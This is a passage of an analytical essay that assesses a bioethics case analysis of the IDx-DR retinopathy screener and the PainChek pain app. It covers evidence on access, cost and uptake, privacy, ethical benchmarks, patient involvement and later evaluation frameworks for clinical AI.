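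Huang and colleagues followed more than 17,000 adult patients a year at Johns Hopkins clinics in Maryland. Between 2019 and 2021, the share who had their annual eye test rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that adopted the AI than at those that did not. At the adopting clinics, it rose by 12.2 points among Black patients and 13.7 points among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It rose by only 0.4 points among Asian patients and 2.8 points among people who did not speak English, though both groups were small. The study did not assign clinics at random, and the pandemic disrupted care during this period, so the AI may not explain the whole difference.

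The study also does not settle the earlier question about alternatives. At the clinics that adopted the AI, 46% of patients were tested before it arrived and 54.5% afterwards. Huang and colleagues count an AI test and an ophthalmologist's examination as the same thing, so the published rates do not show how many patients, if any, swapped the fuller examination for the narrower one.

Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, studied which patients went on to reach the Johns Hopkins eye institute. African Americans made up 64.9% of the 393 patients who came through AI screening and 44.4% of the 3,352 whom doctors had referred. Part of this gap may exist because the clinics that adopted the AI already had a larger share of Black patients. Medicaid patients were no more likely to arrive by one route than the other.

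The claim about access is well supported for young patients at one specialist centre and fairly well supported for Black adults and Medicaid patients in one urban health system, at least for getting tested. Michael Abràmoff, a director of the company and an investor in it, co-wrote all three American studies.

### Cost, sight and actual use

It is less clear whether the system saves money. Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, paid $45.75 per AI eye test in 2023, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*. At that price, testing the 1,000 patients in the example would cost $45,750, or about $220 for each case found. This excludes the cost of the 279 specialist visits that follow, 71 of them unnecessary. Wolf and colleagues say the system saves families money, citing their own earlier work. *Novel artificial intelligence for diabetic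 retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, a 2024 review, warns that false alarms and poor images can raise costs. Overall savings probably depend on how many patients would otherwise have gone without an exam until they needed expensive treatment.

No study described here measured whether patients kept their sight. T.Y. Alvin Liu, who led the 2026 study of arrivals, says that researchers still have to show an effect on long-term vision, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026). *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a review from June 2026, likewise finds that most studies of AI screening for retinopathy measure accuracy and few measure what happens to patients. Early treatment prevents blindness, so a benefit is likely if the people the system flags reach a specialist, and the size of that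 benefit depends on how many of them do.

Few patients had the test in its first years on the market. Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, reports an analysis of the records of nearly five million Americans with diabetes. Only 3,440 of them, less than 0.1%, had an AI eye test from any manufacturer from 2021 to 2023. The annual rate rose only from 58 to 58.6 per 100,000 patients, while the use of older forms of remote eye imaging almost tripled. The records come from 62 healthcare organisations and depend on billing codes, so they may miss some tests. Almost half of the patients who had the AI test were Black, compared with about a quarter of those who had other kinds of imaging.

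The manufacturer has reported installing the system in more than 1,000 clinics, a figure that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* repeats. This figure does not measure how many patients each clinic tests. Clinics with few resources have been slower to adopt the system, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, a company-funded study from December 2024. The study tested LumineticsGo, a newer version that works with a cheaper handheld camera and needs only one photograph of each eye.

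## The argument for putting ethics inside evaluation

Rogers, Draper and Carter use the two cases to argue that people should evaluate clinical AI differently. They do not number their steps, but their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Close study of two products exposed problems that general AI ethics frameworks stress very little.
2. A principle such as transparency guides nobody until someone ties it to a particular feature of a tool.
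3. Tying it to a feature takes technical knowledge of the tool.
4. Appraisals of clinical AI should therefore include ethical benchmarks, ethicists on the evaluating team and outcomes that patients report themselves. Each tool also needs close study of its own.

The claims about principles and technical knowledge hold up well. The claim about what general frameworks neglect is harder to defend, and the recommendations are unfinished.

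### What the general frameworks neglect

Rogers and colleagues say the neglected problems are hype, the absence of patients and the public, and effects on relationships in care. They write that some of these issues have had "little emphasis to date" and accept that existing frameworks had already flagged the rest of their list.

Even this modest claim is in tension with their own summary of the frameworks, a table of the five most common principles in Jobin and colleagues' review. Under transparency, the table includes disclosure of an AI's evidence base and limitations. A conscientious reader who applied that to PainChek's website would have asked how much of the score came from AI, found no answer, and reached much the same criticism of the advertising. The entry also includes "public and stakeholder interactions", which covers at least some patient involvement.

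Nothing in the table deals with how a tool changes the relationship between patient and carer, so this is the best candidate for a real gap. It is also the finding with the least evidence. Rogers and colleagues list possible harms, such as poorer communication, lost trust, and conflict when the AI and the clinician disagree. They also mention a possible benefit, that AI could take over routine work and leave clinicians more time to talk to patients. But they had no observations of these effects for either device. *The need for epistemic humility in AI-assisted pain assessment* (2025), which addresses the same subject, also relies on argument rather than observation. It recommends that developers and clinicians practise epistemic humility, which means recognising the limits of what they know about another person's pain.

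Rogers and colleagues also say that general frameworks may not adequately address beneficence. This is surprising, since beneficence is one of Floridi and Cowls's five principles. It is missing from the table only because the table includes only principles found in more than half of the documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed. A better argument is that beneficence is more demanding in medicine. A general framework may use the word to mean the well-being of humanity, but a doctor has a duty to benefit each patient. A tool that helps most people and fails a few could satisfy the general principle and still breach the duty owed to those few.

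To show that general frameworks lead evaluators to overlook problems, Rogers, Draper and Carter would have needed a second team to apply one to the same devices. Without that comparison, the three findings may owe more to the interests of three bioethicists than to their method. Their best reply is that a problem can follow from a principle without anyone noticing it. A busy hospital committee that reads "stakeholder interactions" may never think to ask whether the families of people with dementia had a say in a pain app. This reply is plausible, and it would be easy to test by giving two groups of evaluators the same 15 items, giving one group a general framework as well, and comparing what they find.

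### Other analyses of the same device

McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) also examined IDx-DR, using a different framework designed for health care. In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, they start from an analogy with drugs. A drug helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and for the right patients, so researchers have to test it together with the rules for using it. McCradden and colleagues call that package an "intervention ensemble" and argue that an AI model is likewise only one part of what benefits a patient.

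Their ensemble has six elements: the use case, the task and its outcome, performance thresholds, performance across patient groups, the conditions and limits of use, and monitoring after launch. The table compares their findings on IDx-DR with those of the 2021 case analysis.

| Question about IDx-DR | Rogers and colleagues | McCradden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does it detect the disease? | Yes, on the trial's evidence | Yes, on the trial's evidence |
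| Do patients end up better off? | No data | No data |
| Who checks it once clinics are using it? | Not raised | No published plan found |
| Is the advertising honest? | Yes | Not raised |
| What guarded the research against bias? | Outside firms held the data | Not raised |
| Who is liable for a wrong diagnosis? | The company, with caveats | Not raised |
| Did patients help to develop it? | No sign that they did | Not raised |

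The agreement on patient benefit is reassuring because two teams with different methods found the same gap. The case analysis covered more issues, particularly on money and honesty, but it left out monitoring. Monitoring matters even for a program that never changes because, as McCradden and colleagues point out, a model can become less accurate when the patients, equipment or clinical guidelines around it change.

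The case analysis also leaves out a question about consent. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* (2021) discusses what patients need to know before IDx-DR examines them, given that doctors normally answer for a diagnosis and this device makes one without a doctor's oversight. Rogers and colleagues discuss consent to research and to the use of data, but not whether a clinic should tell patients that a machine is making the diagnosis. Yet they note in their introduction that transparency can mean making people aware that someone is using AI on them. A general principle would have improved the case analysis on this point.

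Rogers and colleagues claim that going through a tool's life stage by stage "ensures that no issues are neglected", but this approach missed monitoring and consent to an AI diagnosis. A sensible evaluation would study the case first and then check the result against a general list.

Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, replied to the consent article with two co-authors in *Commentary: Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the device's autonomy, bias, consent and European certification. He had also co-written a 2020 article on finding an ethical path for autonomous AI, which Rogers and colleagues cite on liability. His writing doesn't fit well with their suggestion that developers may regard patients' best interests as outside their job. But he is one founder with a product to defend, so his example is weak evidence about developers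 in general. Focus groups like those in *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, published in 2026, are better evidence.

### Faces, retinas and technical detail

Rogers, Draper and Carter best illustrate why principles need technical detail by comparing the patient images that two devices use. "Protect privacy" applies equally to both, but they argue that the risks differ. A stored picture from PainChek would reveal who the resident is, that they have dementia and that someone is assessing them for pain. Deleting the name would not help, because the face identifies the person. A retinal photograph can also identify someone, but people would not recognise the patient by looking at it.

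The comparison depends on whether PainChek stores pictures, which remains in dispute. If the app keeps only the results for the nine facial movements, the ranking could reverse, with IDx-DR holding the more revealing data.

How sensitive an image is also depends on who is looking at it. Rogers and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Poplin and colleagues, who used deep learning to predict risk factors for heart disease from retinal photographs. An insurer with the right software might learn a good deal from such a photograph, while a curious relative would learn nothing. As that software spreads, the same retinal image becomes more sensitive.

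These complications strengthen the general claim, because in each one a change in a technical fact changes the ethical judgement. Rogers and colleagues recommend including ethicists on evaluation teams to interpret the ethical significance of technical specifications correctly, but their own experience suggests that ethicists need engineers just as much. An engineer with access to the app could probably have found out in an afternoon what it stores, which the three bioethicists could not determine from public documents.

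### Benchmarks that nobody has set

Rogers and colleagues ask for ethical benchmarks but do not set any. They say that a demand for beneficence has little force until someone specifies a threshold, such as a reduction in illness or deaths, or an increase in equity. They do not say how to choose the thresholds, except that patients and the public should take part.

An example shows why Rogers, Draper and Carter stopped short of writing a benchmark. Suppose a benchmark for IDx-DR required that 60% of the patients it flags go on to see a specialist. In the Baltimore trial of young people, 16 of 25 did (64%), so the device would pass, but with two fewer it would have failed. A clinic with no eye specialist nearby might fail using the same software. The benchmark would measure the tool and the clinic together, which is what McCradden and colleagues think an evaluation should do, but a company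 could fairly object to losing its approval because of a shortage of ophthalmologists.

Equity is even harder to benchmark. At the Johns Hopkins clinics that adopted the system, annual eye test rates rose far more among Medicaid patients than among patients who did not speak English. Whether this counts as an increase in equity depends on which groups the benchmark specifies. The choice of groups is as much political as technical, which is the best reason to give patients and the public a part in setting benchmarks.

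Another worry is that a company could meet every ethical benchmark and stop thinking about anything the benchmarks leave out. Rogers and colleagues anticipate this, and say that a full evaluation will always need attention to the particular tool as well. On this view, benchmarks set minimum standards, which suit some duties better than others. It would be easy to require that every performance claim on a company's website cite a published study, and an outsider could check compliance in an hour. It is much harder to imagine a threshold for an acceptable relationship between a carer and a resident.

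The lack of numerical thresholds is forgivable in a paper based on two cases. Regulators already agree accuracy targets with companies before a trial, as the FDA did for IDx-DR, which provides a working model for setting ethical thresholds in advance. But until someone sets them, a hospital that accepts the whole argument will not know what to require.

### What patients could add

Patients could help shape a tool and report how its use turned out for them. Rogers and colleagues found no evidence that patients or the public were involved in developing or deploying either device. They warn that, without patient involvement, developers may work on problems that AI can solve or that are profitable, and neglect the ones that matter to patients.

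Their own cases do not support this. Untreated pain in dementia and preventable blindness are plainly important to patients, and the developers chose them without any visible public involvement. The case for involvement is stronger for the details of design and use, where a developer who has chosen the right disease could still miss problems. Relatives could have raised the privacy worries that came up in the care-home interviews on PainChek. Patients might have asked the makers of IDx-DR how people would learn that it does not check for glaucoma.

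Rogers and colleagues call patient-reported outcome measures critical for learning how patients experience care that involves AI. A clinic using IDx-DR could easily ask patients whether the result worried them, whether they understood it, and whether they would have gone to an ophthalmologist instead. Strictly, these questions are about experience, and researchers would also need outcome measures, which record symptoms and quality of life.

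The recommendation is hard to apply to PainChek, because the app is for people who cannot report their pain. Rogers, Draper and Carter do not discuss this. Researchers could ask relatives or care staff to rate a resident's comfort, but then someone else would again be judging the pain, which is the problem the app was meant to solve. They could also ask residents with milder dementia, who may be able to describe what it is like to have a phone pointed at their face, though their answers might not hold for people with severe dementia. Such evidence is better than none, but an evaluator could not treat it as the patients' own account.

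### Checklists, cases and later proposals

Rogers, Draper and Carter returned to the subject in a three-page letter to *Bioethics*, *Reports of new healthcare AI interventions should include systematic ethical evaluations* (2022). The 2021 paper had mainly addressed people who appraise a tool from outside, but the letter, judging by its title, makes ethical evaluation the duty of whoever reports a new one. The change matters in practice because the researchers who run a trial know how they obtained consent and what data they kept, and outsiders often do not. Macquarie University's page for the letter lists a single citation, so it does not seem to have prompted much debate.

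Sounderajah, McCradden and Liu made a similar demand the same year in *Ethics methods are required as part of reporting guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2022). Reporting guidelines list what researchers must disclose when they publish a study. Journals can insist on them, and an ethics item would reach far more tools than bioethicists could study one by one. But researchers might answer it with a stock sentence. Whether they wrote anything like a case analysis would depend on how much detail editors demanded.

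Other proposals fall between a list and a case study. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2022), a review of existing frameworks, describes a checklist by Scott and colleagues that helps clinicians without technical training question an algorithm's validity, usefulness, feasibility, safety and ethics. It also describes how Char and colleagues set out questions and oversight tasks for each stage from conception to use. Their approach resembles the life-cycle ordering in the 2021 paper, except that the questions come before the case.

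*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023), the fullest later study of a single product, takes the opposite approach to sources. It examined Dora, an automated voice agent that phones NHS patients in the UK, for instance after cataract surgery, and decides whether they need to speak to a clinician. In one review of 1,015 calls, 742 patients answered and completed the conversation, and 445 of those no longer needed an appointment.

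Kaas and colleagues adapted the assurance case, a method from safety engineering in which a team states a goal, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each claim with evidence. Their goal was that nobody affected by Dora could reasonably object to its use. Over four workshops they recorded the benefits and risks for patients, clinicians, hospitals and the developer. They considered limits on autonomy only for patients and clinicians, who deal with Dora most directly. They then asked whether the distribution was fair. They insist that the method is not a box-ticking exercise. Using it, they also found an unexpected risk to the autonomy of frontline clinicians, whose interests get little attention in the 2021 list of twelve issues.

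Employees of Ufonia, the company that makes Dora, helped write the paper. This gave the team access to information that Rogers and colleagues lacked, but it also meant the team was not independent. The workshops did not yet include patients, though the team planned to bring in more of the people affected. An outside team with the same access would be better than either arrangement, but a company would have to grant that access or a regulator would have to require it.

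This area now has enough research for a systematic review. *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues, 2025) reviews how people use ethical principles when developing and deploying medical AI. Hospitals may have changed less than the literature. In *The Ethics of Integration*, an August 2026 editorial for the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Yiadom writes that healthcare organisations often still evaluate AI as if it were a standalone technology. The editorial offers no figures, so this is an informed opinion. The FDA's 2025 conditions for PainChek are firmer evidence of change, but they concern accuracy, usability and labelling more than patient involvement or relationships in care.

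Yiadom wants hospitals to monitor how a tool changes the work around it, including how often staff override it and whether its effects differ between groups of patients. An article by Char and colleagues in the same issue provides an example, AI that summarises patients' records. A summary can be accurate in every line and still change what a doctor notices or looks up. Accuracy benchmarks would not detect this, so the hospital would learn of the problem only by studying how its doctors use the summaries.
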